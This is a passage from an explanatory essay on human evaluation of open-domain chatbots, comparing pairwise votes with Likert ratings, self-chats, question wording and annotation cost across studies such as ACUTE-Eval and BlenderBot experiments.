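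The engagingness results are the weakest part of the argument. The raters had just chatted with the chatbots, so their ratings should be compared with votes on human-model chats, where ratings showed five differences and votes showed three. Votes showed more differences than ratings only when Li and colleagues changed both the judging method and the conversations, using self-chats instead. Nobody had rated the self-chats, so ratings might have shown more than five differences there too.

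Dinan and colleagues described Lost in Conversation's lead over Hugging Face in the ratings as statistically significant, but the pairwise votes did not show a significant difference. Readers of conversations from the same competition chose Lost in Conversation only 54% of the time, and a 54% win rate needs about 600 votes to be significant.

Across all the human-model chats, votes showed 17 significant differences in 25 matchups and ratings showed 15. The two extra differences, one on interestingness and one on humanness, both came from comparing the chatbots Interesting and Repetition-controlled. The evidence on person-hours comes from the same pair.

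### When chatbots talk to themselves

Hugging Face's chatbot could hold a conversation with a person, but its self-chats quickly degenerated into unnatural text, and it lost to every opponent when self-chats were compared. Key-Value beat it 74% to 26%, although Hugging Face had won that matchup 55% to 45% in human-model chats and had scored 0.24 points higher in the ConvAI2 ratings. Both ratings came from the same competition, so this matchup is presumably one of the nine for which self-chats gave a significant result. If so, a count of significant results treats this matchup as a success, even though it ranks the two chatbots in the wrong order for anyone who wants to know which one people would rather talk to. The count also treats Lost in Conversation's win over Hugging Face as a success. That win, which rose from 54% in human-model chats to 81% in self-chats, is in the right order, but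 mostly because Hugging Face's self-chats were so poor.

The other systems finished in the same order as before, but the differences between them were somewhat larger in self-chats. Across the 21 pairings without Hugging Face, the system that ranked higher in human-model chats won an average of 59% of comparisons in those chats and 63% in self-chats. At those averages, a study based on self-chats needs about half as many votes to detect the difference. The differences may be larger because a chatbot's mistakes build on each other when no human is there to steer the conversation. This could also explain Hugging Face's misleadingly poor result in self-chats.

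Li and colleagues also considered whether a chatbot could cheat in self-chats by reciting conversations from its training data. Fewer than 1% of Polyencoder's exchanges came straight from the training data. Inquisitive, which opened nearly every chat with the same greeting and reply, had the highest share, at about 10%.

They recommend self-chats for early experiments and advise caution about the conclusions. Roller and colleagues followed this advice with BlenderBot, using self-chats to choose between versions of their own chatbot and human-model chats for the final comparison with other chatbots. Similar versions are likely to handle self-chat about equally well, so comparing them this way makes sense. It is riskier when the chatbots come from different teams, as they did in the tournament.

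### Person-hours for one matchup

To compare the annotation time each method needed, Li and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of dialogues from the engagingness data for the Interesting and Repetition-controlled models, then plotted the chance of a significant result against annotation hours. Votes on self-chats needed the fewest hours, and votes on human-model chats needed more. Ratings never reached significance. They attribute this to bias and variance in whole-number scores.

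The published ratings suggest another explanation. In *What makes a good conversation?*, Interesting had a mean engagingness score of 2.99 and Repetition-controlled had 2.89, with standard deviations of about 0.9 and just over 100 raters each. Detecting a gap of 0.11 standard deviations takes about 1,200 ratings per system, so samples drawn from about 100 were unlikely to show it. Li and colleagues call this "a fairly tight matchup", which is true of the ratings, but Interesting clearly won the vote, with 66% of comparisons. A difference of that size takes only about 77 votes to detect.

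If each choice were as noisy as the difference between two ratings, a gap of 0.11 standard deviations would produce a win rate of about 53%. For the same gap to produce a 66% win rate, choices would have to be about five times less noisy, a far bigger reduction than in any of the experiments with circles, piano notes and the like. But the ratings are imprecise enough that the 95% range for the true gap runs from about −0.14 to 0.34 points, and a gap of 0.34 points would produce a win rate of 61%. The ratings may therefore have understated the gap by chance, in which case the fivefold estimate is too high.

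A single matchup also can't show which method is more efficient in general. For Lost in Conversation against Hugging Face, the same kind of plot would probably have shown that ratings were more efficient. The ConvAI2 organisers found that difference with 200 ratings in all, whereas a pairwise study of human-model chats needs more than 1,200 votes for 80% power at a 54% win rate.

It also matters which hours are counted. If the plotted hours for votes on human-model chats leave out the time spent chatting, they are accurate for a researcher who can reuse old conversations but understate the time needed to test a new chatbot. Self-chats avoid this problem. Researchers also pay for votes they later discard.

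### What else differed between the votes and the ratings

Li and colleagues refused to compare ratings from different papers because the evaluations had been set up differently. But their comparison of votes with ratings has the same problem, because all the ratings came from older studies.

The wording of the questions differed. For engagingness, raters on PersonaChat said how much they had enjoyed talking to the chatbot, while voters chose the speaker they would prefer for a long conversation. For humanness, raters answered "Do you think this user is a bot or a human?" and voters answered "Which speaker sounds more human?" Li and colleagues also tested several wordings and kept those on which workers agreed most, an advantage the older questions lacked.

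The questions probably differ most on interestingness. *What makes a good conversation?* asked raters "How interesting or boring did you find this conversation?", which covers the task and the rater's own contribution as well as the chatbot. The researchers were surprised that chatbots with a richer vocabulary were not rated clearly more interesting, so they showed crowdworkers the same conversations in pairs and asked which speaker was more interesting. The version of the chatbot that Li and colleagues call Interesting had a mean rating only 0.04 points higher than Repetition-controlled, but it won 75.5% of the paired comparisons between them, close to the 71% that Li and colleagues found later.

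Chance can't easily explain this discrepancy. Even the top of the 95% range for the rating gap, about 0.28 points, would correspond to a win rate of only 59%. So either direct choices are much less noisy than ratings here, or the ratings measured something else. The researchers suggested both, proposing that people use the interestingness scale in very different ways and that some may have rated the task instead of the chatbot. If they rated the task, a better-worded rating question might have revealed the difference without a direct comparison.

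The judges' roles also differed, since the raters had taken part in the conversations and the voters had only read them. A participant knows whether the chatbot followed what they meant and whether the exchange was fun, while a reader can compare two transcripts line by line. A study that changes both the judge's role and the method can't separate their effects.

Li and colleagues also removed careless voters, which can make a large difference. In the earlier test of interestingness, the researchers collected 500 votes per comparison and kept roughly 300 after discarding those from low-quality workers. Suppose that 40% of votes come from people who choose at random. A true win rate of 70% then appears as 62%, and the study needs 136 votes instead of 49. Li and colleagues note that raters are harder to screen because a rating scale has no obviously right answer to check them against. This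 gives comparison a practical advantage, but researchers could also give raters a control question, such as asking them to score a conversation with a chatbot that only repeats itself.

The sample sizes explain part of the Wizard of Wikipedia result. *Wizard of Wikipedia* collected 546 rated conversations, including 100 between humans. The other 446 covered four chatbots on two sets of topics, one seen in training and one new, with about 56 conversations per chatbot on each set. The "win margins" use only the new topics, so each chatbot's mean is based on about 56 ratings, not the 100 conversations per chatbot that Li and colleagues describe.

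The votes showed three differences between chatbots that were missed with so few ratings, but not the one the ratings showed between humans and a chatbot. One of the three was the benefit of giving Wikipedia access to the generative chatbot, which composes its own replies. Its mean rating on new topics rose by 0.39 points, or about 1.5 standard errors. That gap would have been just significant with 100 ratings per system. *Wizard of Wikipedia* nevertheless reports a significant benefit, at the 1% level. The new topics alone can't produce that result, so the test must have included the familiar topics, where the gap was 0.81 points. The other two differences, between the generative chatbot and two retrieval chatbots, were only about 0.2 points on new topics and would have taken at least 600 ratings per system to detect.

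The tournament also used more judgments. If each Wizard of Wikipedia pairing received at least 120 votes, the ten pairings received at least 1,200, compared with about 275 ratings for the five contestants. Each rating required a conversation of three to five turns, so the difference in working time was smaller. Still, the tournament produced eight significant results and the ratings produced six, a modest gain for more than four times as many judgments.

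### Humans against chatbots

The one Wizard of Wikipedia difference that voting did not detect was among the largest. On new topics, people rated human partners 1.2 points higher on a five-point scale than the retrieval chatbot that had no access to Wikipedia. But when voters compared conversations, they preferred the human only 48% of the time. Even if this pairing had received only 70 votes, the 95% confidence interval for the human's true win rate would extend only to about 60%.

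The published means and standard deviations are enough to check whether this was an isolated case. The table below compares the actual votes with the win rate each rating gap would produce if a choice were as noisy as the difference between two ratings. "With" and "without" refer to access to Wikipedia.

| Matchup, higher-rated system first | Rating gap | Implied win rate | Actual win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
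| Generative with v. generative without | 0.39 | 58% | 67% |
| Retrieval without v. generative without | 0.58 | 62% | 79% |
| Retrieval with v. generative without | 0.60 | 62% | 75% |
| Retrieval without v. generative with | 0.19 | 54% | 64% |
| Retrieval with v. generative with | 0.21 | 55% | 63% |
| Retrieval with v. retrieval without | 0.02 | 50% | 52% |
| Human v. generative without | 1.80 | 86% | 77% |
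| Human v. generative with | 1.41 | 81% | 73% |
| Human v. retrieval with | 1.20 | 77% | 62% |
| Human v. retrieval without | 1.22 | 77% | 48% |

The votes were more lopsided than the ratings implied in all six matchups between chatbots, but less lopsided in all four matchups between humans and chatbots. The six results for chatbots fit the claim that direct choices are less noisy, though they all depend on the same four sets of about 56 ratings, so a chance error in one chatbot's mean could shift three of them. Less noise can't explain the results for humans, because it would have made those votes more lopsided too.

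The evidence from PersonaChat is mixed. On humanness, the ratings imply that humans should have beaten Interesting about 78% of the time, but they won 59%. Against Repetition-controlled, they won 73%, close to the implied 76%. On interestingness, humans won more often than the ratings implied, with 76% instead of 59% against Repetition-controlled and 64% instead of 58% against Interesting.

People in a live conversation may notice whether the other speaker is listening, which may be hard to see in a short transcript. Retrieval chatbots also reply with sentences that people wrote, so a reader may find little wrong with any single line. Alternatively, raters may have been generous to partners who seemed human, which would have exaggerated the gap in ratings. Li and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody who voted in their study had also chatted or rated. In 2019, a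 developer who trusted the votes would have concluded that a retrieval chatbot with no access to Wikipedia was already as engaging as a person, even though its rating was more than a point lower.

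## How the wording of the question changes the result

Li and colleagues ran a small experiment to find the wordings that workers agreed on most. They wrote 13 wordings covering four qualities, and for each task they picked one pair of conversations by hand. One conversation was between two humans, and the other was between a human and a weak chatbot that kept repeating itself, so the right answer was fairly obvious. About 20 crowdworkers answered each question. They measured agreement as the share of workers who gave the more common answer, which can't fall below 50% when there are two options.

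| Quality | Best wording | Agreement | Worst wording | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" | 87.5% | "Which speaker is more engaging to talk to?" | 82.5% |
| Interestingness | If one is interesting and one boring, who is more interesting? | 86.7% | "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?" | 69.6% |
| Humanness | "Which speaker sounds more human?" | 76.9% | If one is human and one a bot, which is human? | 71.4% |
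| Knowledgeability | If one is knowledgeable and one ignorant, who is more knowledgeable? | 100% | "Which speaker is more well-informed?" | 85.0% |

(Wordings without quotation marks are shortened. For humanness, "Which speaker sounds more like a real person?" tied for first place.)

The results give no general rule for wording the question. Questions that drew a stark contrast, such as interesting against boring, produced the highest agreement for two qualities but the lowest for humanness. Asking which speaker was more boring worked worst of all, possibly because some workers skimmed the question and picked the better speaker out of habit.

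The differences may also be due to chance. Agreement on the four interestingness wordings averaged 77%, and a rate near that level has a standard error of about 9 points when it is based on 20 judgments. If all four wordings were equally good, the highest and lowest rates would still differ by about 19 points on average, which is more than the actual gap of 17. Confirming a 17-point gap between two wordings would take nearly 90 judgments of each.

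Even a precise measurement would have limits because the pair was so easy to compare. High agreement shows that the wording didn't confuse the workers but, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, not that they were judging the intended quality. Asking "Which speaker repeats itself less?" would probably have produced close to 100% agreement on these conversations without measuring engagingness at all. Agreement on an easy pair also doesn't show which wording works best for comparing two good chatbots, when workers have to weigh one strength against another.

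### Rewording and changing the question

Ratings depend on wording too. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, had 18 crowdworkers score the same 40 replies. Chance-corrected agreement was only 0.12 when the question was how specific a reply was to its context. It rose to 0.31 in a second survey, which asked how common the reply was. The second survey also had a clearer explanation and better examples, so the change from "specific" to "common" may not account for the whole increase. "Common" also isn't quite the opposite of "specific", so the workers may have agreed more because they were judging something easier.

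If the meaning stays the same, rewording seems to affect people only a little. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had ten freelancers judge 650 items under paraphrased instructions. One version might ask whether a reply was "understandable" and another whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". Agreement was 0.80, and they put the loss from rewording at 0.07. Five language models lost an average of 0.52 when their instructions varied in the same way. (Subasic and colleagues work for Upwork, a marketplace for freelance labour, which benefits if people look like steadier judges than AI.)

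Changing the question's meaning can have a larger effect. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of short routes in a driving game, where one route might earn more points while the other showed better decisions. Changing only the question moved people's choices towards the criterion the researchers wanted, though the effect was statistically significant only in some settings. Several of the 13 wordings from 2019 also differ in meaning. For example, a person can find a speaker captivating for five minutes and still not want a long conversation.

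### Engaging or knowledgeable

In the Wizard of Wikipedia task, Li and colleagues asked separate questions about the engagingness and knowledgeability of the same chatbots. "With" and "without" again refer to access to Wikipedia.

| Matchup | First system's win rate, engagingness | First system's win rate, knowledgeability | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative with v. generative without | 67% | 79% | +12 |
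| Retrieval without v. generative without | 79% | 85% | +6 |
| Retrieval with v. generative without | 75% | 82% | +7 |
| Retrieval without v. generative with | 64% | 54% | −10 |
| Retrieval with v. generative with | 63% | 70% | +7 |
| Retrieval with v. retrieval without | 52% | 49% | −3 |
| Human v. generative without | 77% | 76% | −1 |
| Human v. generative with | 73% | 56% | −17 |
| Human v. retrieval with | 62% | 47% | −15 |
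| Human v. retrieval without | 48% | 48% | 0 |

If each pairing received 120 votes per question, chance alone would rarely produce a change of 12 points or more. Three matchups changed that much, and in all three a chatbot with access to Wikipedia did better when the question was about knowledge. Workers judged humans clearly more engaging than both of these chatbots but roughly as knowledgeable. A developer could therefore report a large gap between chatbot and human performance, or almost none, depending on which question the workers answered.

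Access to Wikipedia didn't make the retrieval chatbot seem more knowledgeable than its twin without access, which won 51% of their comparisons. This is probably because the people who wrote both chatbots' stock of replies had been looking up facts. Also, readers who don't check facts can judge only how knowledgeable a speaker sounds. *Multi-Stage Prompting for Knowledgeable Dialogue Generation* (2022) therefore defined the more knowledgeable reply as the one with more correct information and told judges to look facts up online when unsure. A chatbot that wins on the 2019 question by fluently inventing facts could lose on this one.

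Asking about engagingness can give a different result from asking about interestingness, even though *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021), a survey, found definitions in the chatbot literature that describe both as willingness to continue the dialogue. In the PersonaChat tournament, Lost in Conversation beat Repetition-controlled 68% of the time on engagingness but only 52% on interestingness. Polyencoder's win rate against Lost in Conversation was higher on interestingness (66%) than on engagingness (53%).

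### One question about three qualities

Suppose a developer tries to save money by asking, "Which chatbot is more engaging, interesting and knowledgeable?" Survey researchers call a question like this double-barrelled because one answer has to cover several questions.

Take the invented chatbots Ash and Birch again, and suppose that every worker would give them the same scores:

| Quality | Ash | Birch |
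|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 3 | 5 |
| Interesting | 4 | 4 |
| Knowledgeable | 5 | 3 |

With equal weights, the chatbots tie. A worker who gives knowledge half the weight, and the other two qualities a quarter each, scores Ash at 4.25 and Birch at 3.75, and so picks Ash. A worker who gives engagingness half the weight scores Ash at 3.75 and Birch at 4.25, and so picks Birch. The two workers vote differently even though they agree on how good each chatbot is at each quality, and the developer never sees the weights that explain the difference.

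If 60% of the workers care more about engagingness, Birch wins 60% of the votes. A chatbot that was slightly better at everything could get the same result. Collecting more votes would only measure this crowd's priorities more precisely. A crowd of students revising for an exam might prefer Ash. Two separate questions would have produced a unanimous vote for Birch on engagingness and for Ash on the other quality, and six votes on each would have been enough for significance.

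Workers may not weigh the qualities at all. *Double Barreled Questions* (Menold, 2020) reports two randomised survey experiments that compared double-barrelled questions with versions that kept only one part. The average answers differed between versions, and at least one single-part version was more valid. Respondents took no longer to answer the double-barrelled questions, and sometimes took less time. Menold concludes that respondents may answer one part and disregard the other.

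If chatbot judges do the same, a mixed question could require many more votes. In the Wizard of Wikipedia results, humans beat the retrieval chatbot that used Wikipedia 62% of the time on engagingness and 47% on knowledgeability. If half the workers answered a mixed question based on engagingness and half based on knowledgeability, humans would win about 54.5% of the time. Detecting that preference with 80% power takes about 970 votes, compared with 136 for the engagingness question alone. A mixed question does little harm when one chatbot is better on every quality, but a developer can't know that without asking about each quality separately.

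A general question such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" also lets the worker decide how much each quality counts. That is reasonable if the developer wants to know which chatbot people would choose by their own standards. The mixed question, however, names three qualities without measuring any of them separately.

No published chatbot evaluation seems to combine all three in one question. Li and colleagues asked about them separately, and *Reason first, then respond* (2021) reused their approach, with separate questions on knowledgeability and engagingness. One of its crowdworkers explained a choice with the words "knowledgeable but don't come off as a know it all", so some judges consider a second quality even when the question asks about only one.

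Some evaluations combine two qualities in one question. In *Conversing by Reading* (2019), judges compared pairs of replies on "informativeness", defined as how interesting and informative they were. *Like hiking?* (2020) compared replies on whether they were "engaging or interesting". In the competition described in *Dialog System Technology Challenge 7* (2019), workers rated how interesting and informative each reply was on a single five-point scale. The organisers then combined this score with a separate relevance score, weighting the two equally.

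Because the equal weighting is public, anyone who cares more about relevance can recalculate the ranking, but nobody can reweight "interesting" and "informative" when a single score combines them. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), which introduced Google's Meena, scored sensibleness and specificity separately before averaging them. In live chats, judges found 97% of human replies sensible and 75% specific, which gives an overall human score of 86%.

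### A study where the question hardly seemed to matter

Smith and colleagues reported that win rates in their pairwise per-turn judgments did not vary much with the question. They compared the 2.7-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot with three variants and asked about preference, humanness and interestingness, with wording adapted from the 2019 study. The question appeared to matter far more when workers judged one chatbot at a time. They marked 70% of BlenderBot's replies as engaging and 70% as human-like, but only 44% as interesting.

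Smith and colleagues suggest that the screen layout may explain this. Workers who judged a single chatbot saw all three questions side by side, which may have helped them tell the qualities apart. The researchers leave open whether workers who compared chatbots understood the three questions in much the same way, or whether chatbots that do well on one quality tend to do well on the others.

But since a win rate only shows how two chatbots compare, it is fairer to set it beside the gap between their scores:

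| BlenderBot compared with | Question | Win rate | Gap in share of replies marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant with no minimum reply length | Preference | 63% | −1 point |
| | Humanness | 63% | 3 points |
| | Interestingness | 68% | 9 points |
| Smaller variant | Preference | 48% | 5 points |
| | Humanness | 51% | 5 points |
| | Interestingness | 49% | 5 points |
| Variant not trained on dialogue datasets | Preference | 80% | 15 points |
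| | Humanness | 81% | 14 points |
| | Interestingness | 71% | 5 points |

Asking about interestingness changed the results in much the same way under both methods. It increased BlenderBot's lead over the variant with shorter replies, reduced its lead over the variant without dialogue training, and made little difference against the smaller variant. Only the single-chatbot ratings could show that workers found fewer replies interesting overall.

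The layout probably doesn't fully explain that lower level. The same workers also scored each conversation from 1 to 5 at the end, again answering all three questions together, and BlenderBot averaged 4.22 for interestingness and 4.19 for preference. Perhaps workers judged a single reply more strictly than a whole conversation. Few people would call "I'm fine, how are you?" interesting, for example, even though it sounds human and keeps a conversation going.

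The question also mattered more when workers compared whole dialogues. Against the variant without dialogue training, BlenderBot won 70% of comparisons on preference, 59% on interestingness and 54% on humanness. At those rates, a study needs 49 votes to detect the lead on preference and about 1,200 to detect the lead on humanness.

### Sounding human and being good to talk to

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of a question is to randomly assign people to different questions about the same material. Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) did this with voices in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*. They took 120 lines that actors had improvised as customer-service agents and had six commercial speech systems read them in eight voices each. In each trial, a listener heard the customer's previous line and then two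 versions of the agent's reply. One group answered "Which agent sounds more like a real person?" and the other answered "Which agent would you prefer to talk to?"

In the first experiment, 455 listeners made 13,649 choices between systems. In the second, 199 other listeners made 5,868 choices between a system and the original actor. Listeners picked the system over the actor 19% of the time when judging human-likeness and 36% of the time when judging preference. They preferred Cartesia, the most preferred system, 49% of the time, level with the actors, but still found the actors more human.

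The rise from 19% to 36% could have a dull explanation. If the preference question is harder to answer consistently, choices become noisier and every win rate moves towards 50%. But noise alone can't explain why the systems changed places:

| System | Chance of beating an average system, human-likeness | Chance of beating an average system, preference |
|---|---|---|
| Rime | 68% | 49% |
| Deepgram | 55% | 40% |
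| ElevenLabs | 51% | 61% |
| Google | 33% | 49% |

The changes for Rime, Deepgram and Google were statistically significant, while the one for ElevenLabs was not. Girard and colleagues also tested whether the strengths on one question were just a scaled-up version of those on the other, and rejected this (p < 0.001). Faster speech and fewer pauses between clauses helped on both questions. Varied pitch mattered more for preference, which may be why customers can be unwilling to deal with a flat, bored voice even when it sounds perfectly human.

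Both agents in a trial spoke the same words, so these results concern delivery rather than content. Written answers can also show a similar split. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) had language models answer questions from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, then rewrote the passages that explained too much. Judges preferred the rewritten answers to matched answers from real users in 67.4% of comparisons, but more often identified the real users' answers as human-written.

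## Experiments that collected both kinds of judgment on the same chatbots

The 2019 tournament compared new votes with ratings from older studies, so the workers, the questions and sometimes the conversations differed along with the method. Smith and colleagues removed most of these differences by collecting both the votes and the ratings themselves, on the same chatbots. The six researchers concluded that no method was best for every pair of chatbots, although two of them, Stephen Roller and Jason Weston, had helped develop ACUTE-Eval.

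### Five methods and four chatbots

All four chatbots belonged to the BlenderBot family. The main one had 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. It had learned first from Reddit discussions and then from several smaller sets of dialogues. Each of the others differed from it in one way, which gave three contrasts:

- Reply length: the same model without a rule that forced every reply to be at least 20 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).
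- Size: a model with 90 million parameters, trained on the same data.
- Fine-tuning: a model of the same size that had learned only from Reddit, and whose replies made less sense in context.

The length comparison is unusually well controlled because Smith and colleagues' published instructions for repeating the study use the same model file for both versions and change only the minimum length, from 20 to 0.

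In each conversation with a person, the worker played a character described in two sentences. The opening message was always "Hi!", and each side spoke six times. The questions were about preference, humanness and interestingness.

| Method | What the worker does | Average amount collected |
|---|---|---|
| Per-turn votes | Chats, and picks one of two replies at each turn | 231 votes in 5.73 hours, per contrast and question |
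| Dialogue votes on human-model chats | Reads two finished chats and picks a speaker | 324 votes in 6.03 hours, per contrast and question |
| Dialogue votes on self-chats | Does the same with two self-chats | As above |
| Per-turn marks | Chats with one chatbot and marks which replies are engaging, human-like or interesting | 411 marked replies per chatbot |
| Likert ratings | Scores that same chatbot from 1 to 5 at the end of the chat | 68 ratings per chatbot, with marks and ratings together taking 4.39 hours |

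Smith and colleagues discarded everything a worker had done, under any method, if that worker's messages in a per-turn task were very short, repetitive or offensive. This removed part of the advantage that screening gave the votes in 2019. The methods still differed because the raters had taken part in the conversations and the dialogue voters had only read them.

### Turning ratings into win rates

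To put ratings and votes in the same unit, Smith and colleagues repeatedly drew ratings of two chatbots at random and counted how often the main model's was higher. Suppose three people give Ash scores of 5, 4 and 2, and three others give Birch 4, 3 and 3. Of the nine possible pairs, Ash's score is higher in five, lower in three and equal in one. Leaving out the tie, Ash's effective win rate is five out of eight, or 62.5%. (Smith and colleagues don't say how they treated ties, which are common on a five-point scale. Dropping them makes any lead look larger.)

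The conversion ignores how far apart the two scores are, so a study needs fewer ratings per chatbot than votes to detect the same win rate.

For the per-turn methods, the main results count conversations instead of replies. When workers vote between replies, a chatbot wins a conversation if the worker chose its reply on more turns than its rival's. When workers mark replies, a conversation counts as a success if the worker gave the mark to at least half of the replies. The table shows the main model's win rate in each contrast.

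| Contrast | Question | Per-turn votes | Dialogue votes, human-model chats | Dialogue votes, self-chats | Per-turn marks | Likert ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply length | Preference | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| | Humanness | 79% | 77% | 83% | 52% | 59% |
| | Interestingness | 84% | 85% | 73% | 60% | 65% |
| Size | Preference | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| | Humanness | 54% | 61% | 55% | 52% | 66% |
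| | Interestingness | 55% | 59% | 57% | 55% | 64% |
| Fine-tuning | Preference | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |
| | Humanness | 93% | 54% | 61% | 62% | 73% |
| | Interestingness | 85% | 59% | 64% | 60% | 70% |

On reply length, Likert ratings gave 58–65%, far below the 77–85% from votes on human-model chats. On size, they gave 60–66%, slightly above the 56–61% from votes. On fine-tuning, they gave 70–73%, above the 54–70% from dialogue votes but below the 85–93% from per-turn votes. Self-chats, like human-model chats, put the main model ahead in all nine rows, which supports using self-chats to compare versions of one chatbot.

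Chance could explain some of these gaps. With 68 ratings per chatbot, an effective win rate has a standard error of about 5 points, compared with about 3 points for 324 votes. Likert ratings' lead on size could easily be due to chance, so there is little evidence for Smith and colleagues' suggestion that ratings suit chatbots that differ slightly in quality but are otherwise alike. They caution that general advice would require testing many more pairs of chatbots. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gaps of 18 to 20 points on reply length, or for the gap on humanness in the fine-tuning contrast, where ratings gave 73% and votes on human-model chats gave 54%.

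Smith and colleagues think the fine-tuning result depends on whether the judge took part in the conversation. A worker in the middle of a chat notices when a reply ignores what they just wrote, especially when a sensible reply is shown next to it, while someone reading the finished chat may not. The workers' written reasons fit this explanation. Those who chose the main model used words such as "follows", "responds" and "contradicts", while those who chose the Reddit-only model more often mentioned a topic, such as Paris or softball.

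### Why per-turn votes gave such high win rates

The 85–93% win rates are partly due to counting each conversation by the majority of its votes. On single replies after the first turn, the main model won 75–84% of the votes. Taking the majority over five turns pushes any lead further from 50%, just as a best-of-five match favours the stronger player more than a single game does. If the turns were independent, a win rate of 82% per reply would become 96% per conversation, and the actual figure was 93%. Taking the majority adds no information and reduces about 190 votes to about 39 results. Smith and colleagues needed more conversations to reach significance when they counted this way, so they went back to single replies to estimate working time.

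They also left out the first turn of the votes and the first two turns of the marks to make the differences between chatbots as clear as possible. On the first turn, the small model had beaten the main one about 70% of the time, probably because it more often answered "Hi!" with a greeting. Ignoring greetings is reasonable, but the Likert ratings covered the whole conversation and so lacked this advantage.

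Per-turn votes and per-turn marks give the fairest comparison of choosing and scoring, because in both cases the worker is in the conversation and judges single replies. We can convert the marks to win rates by drawing one reply from each chatbot and ignoring the draws where both or neither got the mark. For preference, this gives win rates of 49% for reply length, 56% for size and 66% for fine-tuning. The votes, counted over all replies, gave 63%, 48% and 80%. Direct choice therefore produced a much larger lead for reply length and fine-tuning, and a smaller one for size.

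Per-turn voting has the advantage that both replies answer the same message, so an awkward moment in the conversation affects both chatbots equally. But the conversation continues from the chosen reply, so a weak chatbot mostly continues from its rival's replies and has less chance to accumulate mistakes of its own. Per-turn voting also forces people to choose between two replies when both are bad. *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup* applies per-turn judging to four chatbots based on GPT-2 and adds a version in which people can select every suitable reply, or none.

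### Better detection or a taste for long replies?

The reply-length contrast seems to give the strongest evidence for comparison, but it is the hardest to interpret. Smith and colleagues suggest that workers tend to prefer longer replies and that a difference in length is much easier to see side by side, above all when the worker has two whole conversations on the screen. Workers who chose the main model gave reasons such as "detailed" and "longer", while those who chose the other version wrote "simple", "short" and "direct". (The people who chose the shorter replies also wrote shorter reasons, with an average of 7.7 words against 8.9.)

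If people like longer replies because they contain more information, the comparisons revealed a real advantage that mostly did not show up in the ratings. But people may also use length as a shortcut when they have to choose between two texts. In that case, the comparisons created a preference that people would hardly feel when talking to one chatbot at a time, as most users do.

The ratings suggest that longer replies have some appeal by themselves. Workers who saw one chatbot at a time scored the main model 0.46 points higher on interestingness, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. On preference, the gap was only 0.17 points. With a standard deviation of one point, that corresponds to a win rate of about 55%, and even the top of the 95% range for the gap, about 0.5 points, corresponds to only 64%. The win rates in the dialogue votes were 77% and 82%. Either choices are far less noisy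 than ratings, or the two methods measured different things. A difference in how much people noticed length would explain the second possibility.

The win rates can't show which method is more sensitive, because nobody knows independently which version is better. Smith and colleagues expected the main model to win, so they treated a win rate closer to 100% as better. By that standard, any bias towards the expected winner makes a method look more sensitive.

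A sensitive evaluation method can detect irrelevant differences as well as relevant ones. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) used AI models to judge recorded speech. One model gave the same score to recordings and louder versions of them, but chose the louder version 59% of the time in direct comparisons. Another usually gave identical scores whether or not a recording contained extra silence, but chose the version with silence only 7% of the time. Richer content won 57% to 85% of comparisons, though it had no consistent advantage in single scores. People may not behave like these models, but the results show that a difference that appears in choices and not in scores is not necessarily a difference in quality.

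Longer answers can also win votes without doing better on the criteria that matter most. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of AI answers to clinical cases, found that winning answers were systematically longer than losing ones, and that the more preferred answers tended to score worse on safety-critical criteria. Agreement between judges doesn't rule out such a bias. Yang, Chen and colleagues point out in *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of how to assess AI-written legal work, that judges may agree because they all rely on the same surface cue.

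Researchers could test for a length bias by padding good replies with empty phrases and checking whether voters still prefer them. They could also release both versions to the public. Smith and colleagues note that how long people talk to a chatbot, and whether they come back, can measure how engaging it is. Neither measure requires anyone to score or compare chatbots.

### Hours of work

Smith and colleagues also estimated how many hours of crowdwork each method needs before the difference between two chatbots becomes statistically significant at the 5% level. They used a two-sided binomial test for votes and a two-sided t-test for marks and ratings. The t-test compares two averages, taking into account how much individual scores vary. The estimates include the time for each method's compulsory training task. For per-turn votes, for example, workers had two attempts to pick the obviously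 better reply in four pairs. The hours needed roughly followed the pattern of the win rates.

For votes on human-model chats, the estimate also includes the time spent holding the chats, so it depends on how often researchers reuse each chat. Smith and colleagues allowed each chat with one chatbot to be compared once with each chat with the other. N chats per chatbot therefore allow up to N² votes, so ten chats with each are enough for 100.

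This rule can decide which method is cheaper. In the fine-tuning contrast, ratings and votes on human-model chats gave nearly the same win rate for preference, 71% and 70%. Dividing the hours by the number of judgments gives about 67 seconds per dialogue vote and just under four minutes per rated chat. At those speeds, a study with 80% power would need roughly the following:

| Method | Chats with people | Votes | Hours |
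|---|---|---|---|
| Likert ratings | 48 | none | 3.1 |
| Dialogue votes, each chat used once | 98 | 49 | 7.2 |
| Dialogue votes, every possible pair of chats used | 14 | 49 | 1.8 |
| Dialogue votes on self-chats (66% win rate) | none | 77 | 1.4 |

(The estimates leave out training, give the ratings a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and assume that the 6.03 hours covers only voting.)

Dialogue votes therefore cost more than twice as much as ratings if researchers use each chat once, but just over half as much if they reuse chats as often as the rule allows. However, the binomial test treats reused chats as new. If two votes that share a chat have a correlation of 0.1, the 49 votes from 14 chats are equivalent to only about 22 independent votes. Smith and colleagues also warn that a handful of chats may not represent a chatbot.

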